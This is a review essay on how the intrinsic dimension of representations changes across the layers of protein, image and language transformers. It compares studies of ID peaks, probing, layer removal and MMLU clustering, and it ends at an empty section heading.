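In ESM-2, related proteins are farther apart in the last layers, but a linear classifier can still recover most of the superfamily information. In ESMC, a newer model, both scores drop sharply. The accuracy lost by using the last layer therefore varies a lot between models. When Valeriani and colleagues searched for each protein's single closest relative with ProtT5, a plateau layer improved accuracy by only about 6% over the last layer.

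### Expansion, compression and decoding

Valeriani and colleagues compare these transformers to autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short code and rebuild the input from it. In their account, the early layers spread the data over many dimensions, which they liken to kernel methods that add nonlinear combinations of the original features. The network then compresses the data into an abstract representation, and the last layers decode this into predictions about single amino acids or pixels. iGPT-L most closely resembles an autoencoder, because both its ID and its label overlap are roughly symmetrical around the middle of the network.

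An autoencoder typically has a narrow middle layer that forces it to compress. A transformer has no such layer, so if it compresses the data, it has learned to do so.

Checkpoints from training support this. In ESM-2 650M, the early peak had formed by 10,000 steps, while the rest of the profile still resembled that of an untrained model. Most of the drop to the plateau came between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, as the ID of the last layers rose towards its input value. The profile changed little over the remaining 470,000 steps. In iGPT-L, the early peak also formed first, then a deeper dip and the second peak. A network can therefore have the peak without the plateau. Valeriani and colleagues link the drop to the emergence of homology information, but they measured homology only in fully trained models, so whether the two coincide during training is still untested.

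The masked-token objective may explain ESM-2's final rise. Before the first attention step, each vector depends only on the amino acid at that position and possibly on the position itself. Averaging these vectors over a protein leaves little more than the proportions of the 20 amino acids, which can vary in 19 independent ways because they add up to one. The last layers have to distinguish amino acids again, so their average should move back towards these proportions. The same explanation could apply to iGPT, even though it predicts the next pixel instead of a hidden one, because shifting a whole image by one pixel hardly changes an average over all positions.

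Joeres and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In all five ESM-2 models they tested, the last layer best predicted a protein's melting temperature, although this is a property of the whole protein. They point out that melting temperature in this dataset depends strongly on species, which correlates with amino acid composition. They also retrained ESM-2 150M on six other tasks. Performance on the new task generally improved up to the last layer, while the layers became worse at predicting hidden amino acids. The final layers evidently adapt to the output they are trained to produce. If decoding causes the final rise in ID, the rise should shrink in these retrained models, which would be simple to test.

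Masked training doesn't always produce a final rise. In *EVA*, Bandasack, Bouget and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-layer transformer that learns to predict hidden gene expression values. They estimated dimension with TwoNN and three linear measures, and report that its gene representations collapse into a low-dimensional structure after the second-to-last layer. They measured individual gene vectors, not pooled samples, so the comparison with ESM-2 is loose. But the direction of the final change may depend on what the model has to output, since EVA's decoder needs only three numbers per gene, while ESM-2 has to predict one of 20 amino acids.

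Joeres and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify hidden amino acids. The error fell almost steadily with depth, including across the layers where the ID is flat, so the model starts computing its answer before the boundary between compression and decoding in the ID profile.

The expansion phase has less support. As in Ansuini and colleagues' brightness experiment, the early peak in ESM-2 could occur because the network discards a dominant feature of the input, such as protein length or overall composition. Valeriani and colleagues acknowledge that brightness and image resolution can change the ID near the input and output, but they did not try removing such a feature from their proteins.

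### Later measurements on proteins

Some of the same stretches appear with a very different method. Mean pooling discards the order of a protein's amino acids. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen, 2025) keeps that order by joining the vectors of successive amino acids into a curve through the model's ambient space. It treats curves that differ only by position or rotation as the same shape, corrects for the curvature of the space the shapes lie in, and computes a participation ratio for the shapes of 1,377 proteins. In ESM-2, this measure of dimension rises in the early layers and then contracts, and it also has a second peak. Larger models expand more. The protein model Ankh behaves similarly but contracts more strongly in its later layers, so the early expansion is more consistent across these studies than the final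 rise.

An erratum to the paper reports that the original analysis included the special tokens that mark the start or end of a sequence, whose vectors are unusually long. Removing them raised the estimated dimensions but kept the pattern of expansion and contraction, so the levels of such curves depend on details of the analysis. Linear measures of a different kind also give different numbers. Hakim, Roy and Rahman (2025) found in *Isotropy and Geometry of Pretrained Protein LMs* that several protein models effectively use only 2 to 5 dimensions, but that ProteinBERT uses 120.

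The most direct follow-up is by Joeres and colleagues, who also used TwoNN, mean pooling and neighbourhood overlap. Averaged over their 13 models, the overlap between consecutive layers was high except near the two ends, as in the original study. But the ID rose in the early layers for only two of the nine datasets, SCOPe40 (a version of SCOPe without closely similar sequences) and a set of proteins that bind small molecules, so the early peak depends on the dataset. The ID stayed below 10 for most datasets and layers.

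Lack of variety in the data may explain some of the flat profiles. One dataset contains 54,024 variants of a single fluorescent protein, which may differ in few ways at any layer. But this can't explain every flat profile, because the datasets used to predict solubility and location in the cell contain thousands of unrelated proteins. Neighbourhood size may also matter. The two datasets with an early rise have the fewest proteins, 15,176 and 12,317, and with fewer proteins TwoNN compares more distant neighbours. Valeriani and colleagues, who found the clearest peaks, had thinned their data to about 6,300 proteins. Running all nine datasets at the same size would show how much of the difference comes from dataset size.

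Skipping layers gives a different picture of the stages. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models from seven families. They skipped one layer at some positions of a protein and measured how much this changed later layers at other positions. In ESM-2 and the other models that don't read strictly from left to right, they found two runs of layers, one early and one late, where skipping a layer had little effect. Neighbouring layers within each run also had similar representations. They suggest that this reflects stages like those Lad and colleagues proposed for language models.

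The late run fits the plateau, where neighbours hardly change. The early run is harder to reconcile with the ID profile, because pooled neighbours change fastest in the early layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers may refine features at each position with little immediate effect on other positions. If so, a layer could change a protein's average representation a lot without immediately affecting the rest of the sequence much. The pattern differs in ESM3, which also accepts protein structures. Its weakest effects are in the early layers, and it represents a protein's sequence and structure very similarly for about the first 60% of its depth. Siji and colleagues did not estimate ID, so nobody yet knows how closely their stages match the ID peaks and plateaus.

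### Choosing a layer without labels

Valeriani and colleagues propose choosing layers without labels by finding where the ID reaches a relative minimum after the first peak. In ESM-2, these layers are the plateau. The rule works well for superfamilies and, in the larger iGPT models, for ImageNet classes, but they based it on these same examples.

Joeres and colleagues tested this more broadly, on 15 prediction tasks. The last layer was best in only 21% of the 186 combinations of model and task with linear predictors, and in 16% with nearest neighbours, which supports looking at earlier layers. Predictions about mutants of a single protein often worked best in shallow layers, while predictions about individual amino acids, such as whether each belongs to a helix, kept improving almost to the end. They conclude that the ID and overlap curves do not predict the most useful layer "on their own".

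Even within ESMC's later layers, the best choice depends on the task. *Automated Protein Motif Localization using Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports the strongest signal for short functional patterns in about layers 21 to 31 of 36, and a weaker one after that. *KinForm* (2025) uses layers 32 and 34 to predict two properties of enzyme reactions. Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen found that ESM-2 represents three-dimensional structure most faithfully shortly before the last layer. A plateau that spans half the network is too wide to identify the best layer for each task. A fair test of the rule would compare it with simply taking the middle layer.

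The best layer may depend more on the data than on the task. When Joeres and colleagues compared two tasks on the same dataset, such as sorting proteins into two or ten locations in the cell, performance usually rose and fell at similar layers. In *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Civale, Semeraro and colleagues (2026) studied Tahoe-X1, a 24-layer model of gene activity in single cells, and found that changing the data could move the best layer almost from one end of the model to the other. For ordering developing blood cells in time, the best layer was at about 60% of the depth. For comparing the effects of switching off different genes in immune cells, the best layer was the first one when the cells were resting, at 13% of the depth eight hours after activation, and at 96% after 48 hours. Scores at 48 hours were nearly level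 across the second half of the network, however, so the layer at 96% was only slightly better than others in that half. An ID profile estimated separately for each cell state might shift in the same way, but Civale and colleagues did not measure ID.

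## What is the evidence for an abstraction phase in language models?

In protein and image transformers, Valeriani and colleagues found the most abstract content in the low-dimensional layers after the early peak in intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues argue that language models instead first form an abstract representation of a text at the peak itself, and that they do so in a distinct phase rather than by gradual refinement. Their evidence consists of many separate observations, some of which support a distinct phase much more strongly than others.

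### The peak in five models

The five models were OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, each with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The texts came from three collections that resemble the models' training data: Bookcorpus (novels), the Pile (a broad mixture) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). From each collection, Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 different sequences of 20 tokens, counting words and punctuation marks as tokens, and split them into five partitions of 10,000. The sequences could end mid-sentence. At every layer, the researchers took the vector for each sequence's last token and used GRIDE to estimate the ID, with a neighbourhood size chosen for each model and collection.

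In four of the models, the peak starts at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it comes later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also have a second peak towards the end of the network. It is usually lower than the first, but in OLMo it is just as high. Cheng and colleagues don't analyse the second peak, so their claims about OLMo's peak cover only the first of two equally high peaks.

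The peak in intrinsic dimension is lower for Bookcorpus than for the other two collections, but it starts at nearly the same layer. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in Pythia and OPT, the two models tested at that length. Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters have the same kind of profile as the one with 6.9 billion. The peak gets higher with model size, with most of the increase between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

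### Where a peak begins and ends

A peak has an obvious maximum but no obvious edges. The inflection point that Cheng and colleagues use as its end is where the fall in ID starts to slow down. The beginning is the layer at which the climbing curve reaches the same height as the end. This made-up profile shows how the rule works:

| Layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
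| ID | 9 | 12 | 20 | 25 | 29 | 32 | 34 | 33 | 30 | 26 | 23 | 21 |

The ID falls fastest between layers 13 and 14, so the peak ends at layer 14 with an ID of 26. On the way up, layer 9 is the first with an ID of at least 26, so the peak runs from layer 9 to layer 14. (The paper puts the beginning at the *last* layer before the maximum that is as high as the end. Read literally, that would be layer 10, right beside the maximum, but only the first such layer fits the long peaks that the authors report.)

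The height at which the peak ends also determines where it begins, so one small bump on the way down can move both edges. If the estimate at layer 12 were 31.5 instead of 33, the fall would already slow down there, and the peak would shrink to layers 10 to 12. The edges also depend on the rule used to find them. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the nearest inflection point on each side of the maximum. The climb in the example is steepest between layers 6 and 7, so under this rule the peak would start at about layer 7.

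The maximum is at the same layer under both rules, but claims about where a peak starts or what happens "within the peak" depend on the rule. A peak from layer 7 to layer 20 covers 14 of 32 layers, so any curve that levels off near the middle of the network will probably do so inside it.

### Newer and larger models

Several groups have since measured other language models. Baroni and colleagues added three newer ones. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) covered a wider range of sizes. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of 28 models while they answered multiple-choice questions.

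| Work | Models | Texts | ID profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baroni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-12B | 100-word Wikipedia passages | Peak in the middle layers of all six, and a second, late peak in three |
| Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello | OPT (125M, 1.3B, 13B), Pythia (160M, 410M, 6.9B) | 20-word passages from the Pile | Usually a peak in the middle layers |
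| Schulte and Rügamer | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Pythia-6.9B | Wikipedia passages | Rise, mainly in the early layers |
| Osman and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and six others | Wikipedia passages cut off at a chosen noun | Depends on how many different nouns the passages end on |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Phi and Gemma | Multiple-choice questions and simple arithmetic | Clear hump in the feed-forward outputs, smoother change in the residual stream |

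Bavaresco and colleagues also report high-dimensional stretches of layers in Qwen3 and in KaLM Embedding, which outputs a vector for each text. Estimated ID therefore commonly rises through the early layers or towards the middle, at least for last-token vectors from varied running text.

Joshi and colleagues found the hump mainly in what each layer's feed-forward network adds to the residual stream. In the residual stream itself, which Cheng and colleagues measured, the ID changed more smoothly and more nearly in one direction. The prompts may explain the difference, because all the questions in a dataset share a template and so vary less than random passages do. But because of this difference, we can't simply count the 28 models as 28 replications of the peak.

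The largest model in the table has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Evidence from larger models uses measures other than ID. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared how the much larger DeepSeek-V3 represents sentences and their translations. It found that, for all six pairs of languages, one language's representations best predict the other's in a set of central layers. This fits the idea of an abstract middle stage, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3's ID peaks there.

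### Shuffled text and untrained models

To check whether the peak depends on meaningful language, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection and cut them into new 20-token sequences. This kept the frequency of every word but destroyed grammar and coherence. The ID then stayed low through all the layers, and the peak largely disappeared.

Word frequencies alone therefore can't explain the peak. But shuffling removes grammar, topic, familiar phrases and any chance of predicting the next token at once, so the result doesn't show which of them the peak depends on. A milder change, such as keeping each sentence's grammar while replacing its nouns and verbs, could help separate them.

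Shuffling has the opposite effect when the cloud consists of the tokens of a single text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama, Mistral, Pythia and OPT on 2,244 texts from the Pile, each 1,024 tokens long. The ID of a text's tokens also peaked in the early to middle layers, but shuffling the tokens raised the peak, and in one text that they shuffled to different degrees, more shuffling raised it further. They suggest that the tokens of a coherent text share meaning, which lowers the ID, and that their result contradicts Cheng and colleagues' because the two studies used different kinds of cloud. Thousands of unrelated texts have no common meaning for shuffling to destroy. A high ID is therefore not in itself a sign of linguistic processing, and Cheng and colleagues' interpretation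 applies only to clouds of whole texts.

Cheng and colleagues followed the peak as it formed, using copies of Pythia that its developers had published from many points in training. Across 143,000 training steps, the ID rose in every layer and the profile became more peaked. However, the neighbourhood size also differed between some steps; on two collections, they used the 4th and 8th neighbours at step 512 but the 32nd and 64th at step 4,000. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello saw the same development, and also found that the layer with the highest ID moved during training before settling at layer 13.

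The untrained network has the same layers in the same order, so the peak must come from what the model learns, not from its depth or architecture. But nearly all of a model's abilities improve during training, so a growing peak would correlate with many of them, whether or not they are related to abstraction.

### Which texts are neighbours

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the peak coincides with a change in which texts lie close together. For this they used information imbalance, a measure of how badly the nearest neighbours in one representation, A, predict those in another, B:

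$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j \,:\, r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

Here $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of text $j$ among the neighbours of text $i$ in A. The condition $r^A_{ij}=1$ selects each text's nearest neighbour in A, and the sum adds up the ranks of those neighbours in B.

Suppose there are ten texts, and their nearest neighbours in A have ranks 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1 in B. The ranks add up to 16, so the imbalance is $2 \times 16/10^2 = 0.32$. If A gave no information about B, the average rank would be 5 and the imbalance would be 1. If every text had the same nearest neighbour in both, the imbalance would be 0.2, the minimum for ten texts. This minimum approaches zero as the number of texts grows. With 10,000 texts, an imbalance of 0.1 means that a text's nearest neighbour in A ranks 500th in B on average.

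The imbalance from A to B can differ from the imbalance from B to A. If A captures a text's topic and tone while B captures only its topic, close neighbours in A are also close in B, but close neighbours in B can be far apart in A. Baroni and colleagues checked that the measure responds to meaning by comparing sentences with near-paraphrases, made by changing one clause from active to passive. The imbalance was close to 0, compared with about 1 when they paired the same sentences at random.

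In Cheng and colleagues' models, the imbalance from each layer to the first layer is high around the ID peak, and in most of them it has a local maximum there. Texts that are nearest neighbours at the peak therefore tend to be far apart in the first layer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. But information can survive without affecting which inputs are nearest, as the linear classifiers on ESM-2's last layer showed. Little context can have been mixed in by the first layer, so its last-token vectors probably depend mostly on the final word. The high imbalance may mainly reflect that texts no longer group by that word.

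For each layer, they also counted how many of the layers directly after it are predicted well, meaning with an imbalance of at most 0.1. This number dips at the ID peak, which suggests the representation is changing quickly there. Some of the dip could come from the high ID itself, which makes neighbours less stable, as in ESM-2. The imbalance from each layer to the last one had no clear relation to the first peak.

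The comparison between different models is harder to explain as high ID simply making neighbours less stable, because models should then agree least at their peaks. For most pairs of models, the imbalance was lowest where their two peaks overlapped, so these layers arrange the same texts in similar ways even though the models were trained separately. Pythia and OPT, which have the highest IDs, also predicted the other models' neighbours better than those models predicted theirs.

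However, some layers outside the peaks also matched well, so high ID isn't necessary for agreement. The result also depends partly on the measure. Cheng and colleagues tried three other ways of comparing representations, and only linear CKA gave a pattern they could interpret. Neighbourhood overlap, which had worked well for proteins, did not.

### What classifiers can read from each layer

The most direct evidence about abstraction comes from probes, small classifiers that learn to read a property of a text from its hidden vector. Cheng and colleagues trained probes at every layer for five tasks from an existing collection:

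| Task | What the probe must decide | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls into | Starts to drop sharply at the onset of the peak or just before |
| Word Content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Drops after the first few layers and tends to recover after the peak |
| Bigram Shift | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Reaches or nears its maximum within the peak |
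| Coordination Inversion | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | Same |
| Odd Man Out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Same |

The probes' accuracy stayed at chance when the correct answers were shuffled, so the probes were using information in the model's vectors and not just memorising examples.

In four of the five models, the ID peak covers similar layers, so probe accuracy could depend on depth alone and still line up with the peak. OPT is especially informative because its peak starts about ten layers later, as do the changes in its probe accuracy. Accuracy on Sentence Length holds up until the peak begins, and accuracy on the other three tasks levels off later than in the other models. OLMo also departs from a pure depth effect, because some of its probes have a late maximum near its second ID peak. These are only two models, but they suggest that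 the ID profile gives some information about probe accuracy that depth does not.

The choice of tasks weakens the evidence somewhat. The authors dropped five of the collection's ten tasks. Three were so easy that accuracy was close to its maximum at every layer. The other two test the shape of a sentence's grammatical tree and its top-level parts, and the authors found the results hard to interpret. They blame the automatic grammatical analyses behind those two tasks. They may be right, but without these tasks, word order is the only test of syntax.

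The abstract information also helps with practical tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise positive film reviews and toxic comments. Accuracy on both tasks levelled off within the peak in intrinsic dimension and stayed high in later layers.

Later probing experiments mostly found the same pattern. Baroni and colleagues repeated the three syntactic and semantic tasks on their six models and found that accuracy tends to be highest within the intrinsic-dimension peak, although they call the results "somewhat noisy". Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also found that probes for meaning did best near the peak in their models. But accuracy on surface features declined over the layers without any relation to the peak, so the loss of surface form is less well established than the gain in abstract information.

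This evidence concerns only the beginning of a phase. Accuracy on syntax and meaning rises, levels off somewhere inside the peak, and then stays about the same while the ID falls. The probe results would be the same if the model built an abstract representation over the first half of the network and kept it, with nothing special happening where the peak ends. Only accuracy on Word Content changes after the peak, and Cheng and colleagues think this is because the model is preparing to output a particular word. They also write that the model "undergoes a phase transition" instead of refining its representations gradually. A phase transition would require accuracy to jump within a few layers, but they show only that it levels off somewhere within a peak that can span 14 layers.

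### Do better models peak earlier?

If a model finishes analysing the text at the peak, an earlier peak would leave more layers for working out the next token. Cheng and colleagues tested this with average surprisal, which measures how unexpected the actual next tokens are to a model, so lower values mean better prediction. They compared surprisal with the onset and height of the peak for each combination of model and collection, using Spearman correlations, which depend only on the order of the values.

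Surprisal was higher when the peak in intrinsic dimension started later, with a correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01). It was lower when the peak was higher, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09) and could easily be due to chance.

Each correlation uses 15 points, but these come from only five models, each measured on the same three collections. The onset of a model's peak hardly changes between collections, so the onset correlations have only about five independent values, and OPT's is far from the rest. With five points, even a correlation of 0.7 would have a p-value of about 0.23. The onset also depends on the rule used to decide where a peak begins.

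Differences between the text collections could by themselves create a correlation between peak height and surprisal. Peaks are lowest on Bookcorpus, which the paper describes as the collection least like the models' training data, so the models may also predict its text less well. Within each model, that would link low peaks to high surprisal even if peak height had nothing to do with the model's quality.

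Comparing many sizes of one model family would be a better test, because the models share most of their design and training data. Joshi and colleagues report that intrinsic dimension tends to peak earlier in larger models, which fits the hypothesis, but the clear peaks they found are in the feed-forward outputs.

### Sentences that differ by one word

Baroni and colleagues studied the peak's function using pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but different structures. In one set, "and" joins four clauses in a row. In the other, "that" replaces "and", so each clause sits inside the one before it, as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". The final words are the same in both sets. The researchers located each model's peak on ordinary text, then estimated the ID of each set separately with TwoNN.

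In all six models, the nested sentences eventually had the higher ID. The two curves started out together and usually separated at the peak or just before it, though much earlier in Qwen. The difference was strong with four clauses, weaker with three, and small or absent with two. In five of the six models, the nested sentences also became better at predicting the neighbours of the flat ones than the reverse, starting at about the same depth. That makes sense if the nested version contains everything in the flat one plus information about who is saying what.

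This contrast is stronger evidence than shuffled text that the peak layers respond to grammatical structure, because the final word and nearly all the other words are identical. But two other contrasts suggest that not all deep grammatical processing happens at the peak. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") had a higher ID than versions with the clause at the end, but mostly before the peak. Ambiguous sentences had a slightly higher ID than unambiguous ones across most of the network. The higher ID of nested sentences also continues after the peak, so it too marks the start of grammatical processing rather than the end.

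### Removing layers

Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers, or limit their dimension, to establish a clearer causal link between intrinsic dimension and language processing. Baroni and colleagues have since removed layers one at a time, as Lad and colleagues did, and counted how often the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same.

For the four-clause sentences, removing a layer inside the peak changed the prediction noticeably more often in four of the six models (Llama, OLMo-2, Pythia and Mistral). In Qwen, the most sensitive layers for nested sentences came just after the peak. In Gemma, they came late in the peak but mattered more for the flat sentences. Measuring the change in all of a model's next-token probabilities, instead of only its top choice, gave similar results.

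The authors interpret this as evidence that the peak layers build structure that matters especially for nested sentences. However, the paper is inconsistent, because its appendix describes the dip in Mistral as specific to the *flat* sentences and similar to the dips in Llama, OLMo-2 and Pythia. This may be a slip, but if it isn't, it would weaken the connection with nesting.

For the other two contrasts, removing a layer had strong effects only near the beginning and end of the network, much as Lad and colleagues had found. If the peak layers did most of the processing of grammar and meaning, removing one should have had strong effects on these sentences too. Neighbouring layers may compensate for a single missing layer, so a better test would remove a run of peak layers and compare the damage with that from removing an equally long run elsewhere.

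Even a clear result would be about what those layers do, not about their ID. Baroni and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept and say that the mechanism connecting ID with linguistic complexity is still unknown.

### Limiting the dimension

The second experiment is harder because nobody has a simple way to lower one layer's ID without changing anything else. The closest attempts limit linear dimensions instead.

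Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, studied the feed-forward networks of 58 models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, Kim counted the principal components needed to reconstruct the network's inner vector with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In 76% of the models, the middle third of the layers needed more components on average than the outer thirds.

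Kim then trained smaller "student" models to imitate four of these models, giving each student the same total feed-forward width but distributing it differently across layers. Students whose layer widths matched the measured dimensions scored 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher on average over five benchmarks than students with equal widths. Students with the reverse pattern, where layers with a high measured dimension were narrow, did worst for all four models. So performance depends on whether the layers with a high linear dimension are wide enough.

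However, these dimensions aren't consistently larger where the ID peaks. For example, they aren't larger in the middle of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or OLMo-2-13B, although Baroni and colleagues measured a clear ID peak in all three models. Kim's experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a high ID in the residual stream is necessary.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) describes a more direct restriction, which keeps only some directions of the activation vector in GPT-2 small. A few directions were enough to read off how uncertain the model was about the next token, but preserving its full set of predictions took about half as many directions as the vector has dimensions. The TwoNN estimate of the ID was in the low teens at every depth. Keeping only as many linear directions as a layer's ID would therefore damage far more than its abstract content.

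*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that researchers could use to study the peak in intrinsic dimension. At a chosen layer, the method keeps only the variation within a learned subspace of fixed dimension, replaces the rest with its average over ordinary text, and runs the remaining layers normally. Repeating this with different layers and subspace dimensions shows how many dimensions a task needs at each layer. If the peak layers build the abstract representation, tasks that depend on grammar and meaning might need more dimensions there than tasks about surface form, and the difference should shrink outside the peak.

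Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello instead changed what a model represents and measured the effect on its ID. They fine-tuned one layer of a speech model to predict brain recordings, which increased both the layer's semantic content and its ID. They also built random features with a high ID, and these predicted brain activity poorly. They conclude that high ID is probably a side effect of learning rich features and not what makes those features useful. In that case, lowering the ID of a peak would harm a language model only if it also removed the features.

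## Is meaning best encoded at the peak or in the layers after it?

Valeriani and colleagues recommend taking representations from the layers where the intrinsic dimension (ID) reaches a minimum after its first peak. Cheng and colleagues think that in language models, semantic processing "first takes place under the early ID peak". They say their results contradict Valeriani and colleagues' view, which favors the low-dimensional "valley". Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio co-wrote both papers.

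Cheng and colleagues looked for the layers where a trained classifier can first detect abstract properties of a text, while Valeriani and colleagues looked for the layers where inputs with the same label lie closest together. Abstract properties could become detectable several layers before inputs with the same label are closest together.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose a layer represents each of six film reviews by two numbers. The first number depends on the review's final word, and the second is 0 for a negative review and 1 for a positive one:

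| Final word | Negative review | Positive review |
|---|---|---|
| film | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| plot | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |
| cast | (20, 0) | (20, 1) |

A linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 on the second number classifies every review correctly. But each review's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 1, has the same final word and the opposite sentiment. The nearest review with the same sentiment is 10 away. Label agreement among nearest neighbours is therefore 0, which is worse than chance.

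Now suppose a later layer divides the first number by 20. Each review's nearest neighbour is now 0.5 away and has the same sentiment, so label agreement is 1. The probe remains perfect. The later layer has only made the final word matter less, without adding any information about sentiment.

In a real network, the irrelevant variation might cover 20 directions instead of one. If a layer shrank all 20 until they were small compared with the distances between neighbours, the ID would fall while label agreement rose. Label agreement could then be highest in the low-dimensional layers after the peak, even if sentiment was decodable throughout the peak.

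In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the correctness of an answer behaves somewhat like sentiment in this example. The team gave 11 language models correct and incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained linear probes to tell the answers apart. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unsupervised features of the same vectors scored only 0.51 to 0.62, so correctness is not the main source of variation among the vectors. In one comparison, the team projected the vectors onto eight directions chosen using the labels, and a vote among the ten nearest neighbours then did almost as well as a linear probe (0.748 against 0.773). The projection had removed most of the irrelevant variation, much as the later layer does in the example.

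Cheng and colleagues' test is especially lenient for grammar and meaning because it probed for them with small neural networks, which can also detect information that is not encoded along any single direction.

### Sentiment in language models

Valeriani and colleagues tried their approach on two language models, using sentiment-labelled sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They did not find a second peak like iGPT's in GPT-2-XL. Llama-2-70B's profile had three peaks and two minima. Its label agreement was highest at the first minimum, at about 30% of the depth, or roughly layer 24 of 80.

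They describe these analyses as preliminary. The Llama result covers one model, one dataset and one label. It supports their rule only for the first of the two minima, so someone who simply looked for a minimum could have chosen the wrong one.

In Cheng and colleagues' models, the accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment levelled off within the peak. Together, the two results look like the film-review example, where sentiment is decodable first and dominates the distances later. But the two groups may instead be describing similar layers under different names. In a 32-layer model, 30% of the depth is about layer 10, which lies inside the peak for four of Cheng and colleagues' five models.

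Depths can be compared only roughly across models, and Llama-2-70B's ID profile also depends on the texts, with a much less distinct peak on multiple-choice questions. Running both tests and the ID estimate on the same model, texts and vectors would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Topics before the peak, answers after it

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, followed two properties through the same networks. They took 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects and offers four answers, A to D. They compared six Llama and Mistral models in three settings:

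- zero-shot, where the prompt contains only the question
- few-shot, where up to five solved examples come before the question
- fine-tuned, where the prompt contains only the question but the model has had extra training on questions of this kind

The cloud contained one last-token vector per question, and GRIDE estimated its intrinsic dimension (ID) from the distances to each point's 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours. In Llama-3-8B, the ID rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak around layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 with no examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning.

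The team then divided each cloud into clusters, one around each distinct maximum in the density of points. They compared the clusters with the subjects and with the answers using the adjusted Rand index. This index counts the pairs of questions that two groupings both put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance, so that 0 is a random match and 1 a perfect one. The table shows roughly the highest value in each setting:

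| Model | Subjects, zero-shot | Subjects, five examples | Answers, five examples | Answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 |

With five examples, the clusters matched the subjects best at layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 7 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and layer 5 of 32 in Mistral, all long before the peak. Related subjects were also close together, with medicine near biology and physics near chemistry. Clusters that matched the answers formed only in the second half of the network. A second collection of about 6,700 questions gave a similar division in Llama-3-8B.

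Neither side of the dispute predicts that the vectors match subjects best while the ID is still rising. However, the prompts may explain much of this result. MMLU provides only five worked examples per subject. If a prompt's examples come from the same subject as its question, as is usual for this test, then all the five-example prompts on a subject contain the same five examples. Their early vectors could be similar because the prompts share most of their words. With zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples, the match with subjects was much weaker and, in Llama-3-8B, spread over roughly the first 13 layers.

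The later fall in the subject index is also hard to interpret. After the peak, the clouds had only 10 to 20 clusters, too few for each of the 57 subjects to have its own, but a linear probe might still have identified the subject.

Whether a layer appears to encode the answers depends on the test. With five examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B answered 65.1% of the questions correctly, about the same as after fine-tuning (64.8%). The unembedding is a linear map, so the answers must have been linearly readable from the last layer in both cases. Yet the representations clustered by answer only after fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues explain that points can lie on the correct side of a decision boundary without forming separate clusters.

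They interpret the ID peak as a border between two groups of layers, whereas Cheng and colleagues see it as a phase in its own right. Fine-tuning changed the later layers most, which supports a border of some kind. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral, the overlap between a question's neighbours before and after fine-tuning fell from about 0.5 at layer 13 to 0.3 at layer 17. But the change in the middle of the network does not require an ID peak, because Llama-2-7B, the least accurate model, had no peak and its clusters still changed in the same two-phase way.

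### When the answer appears

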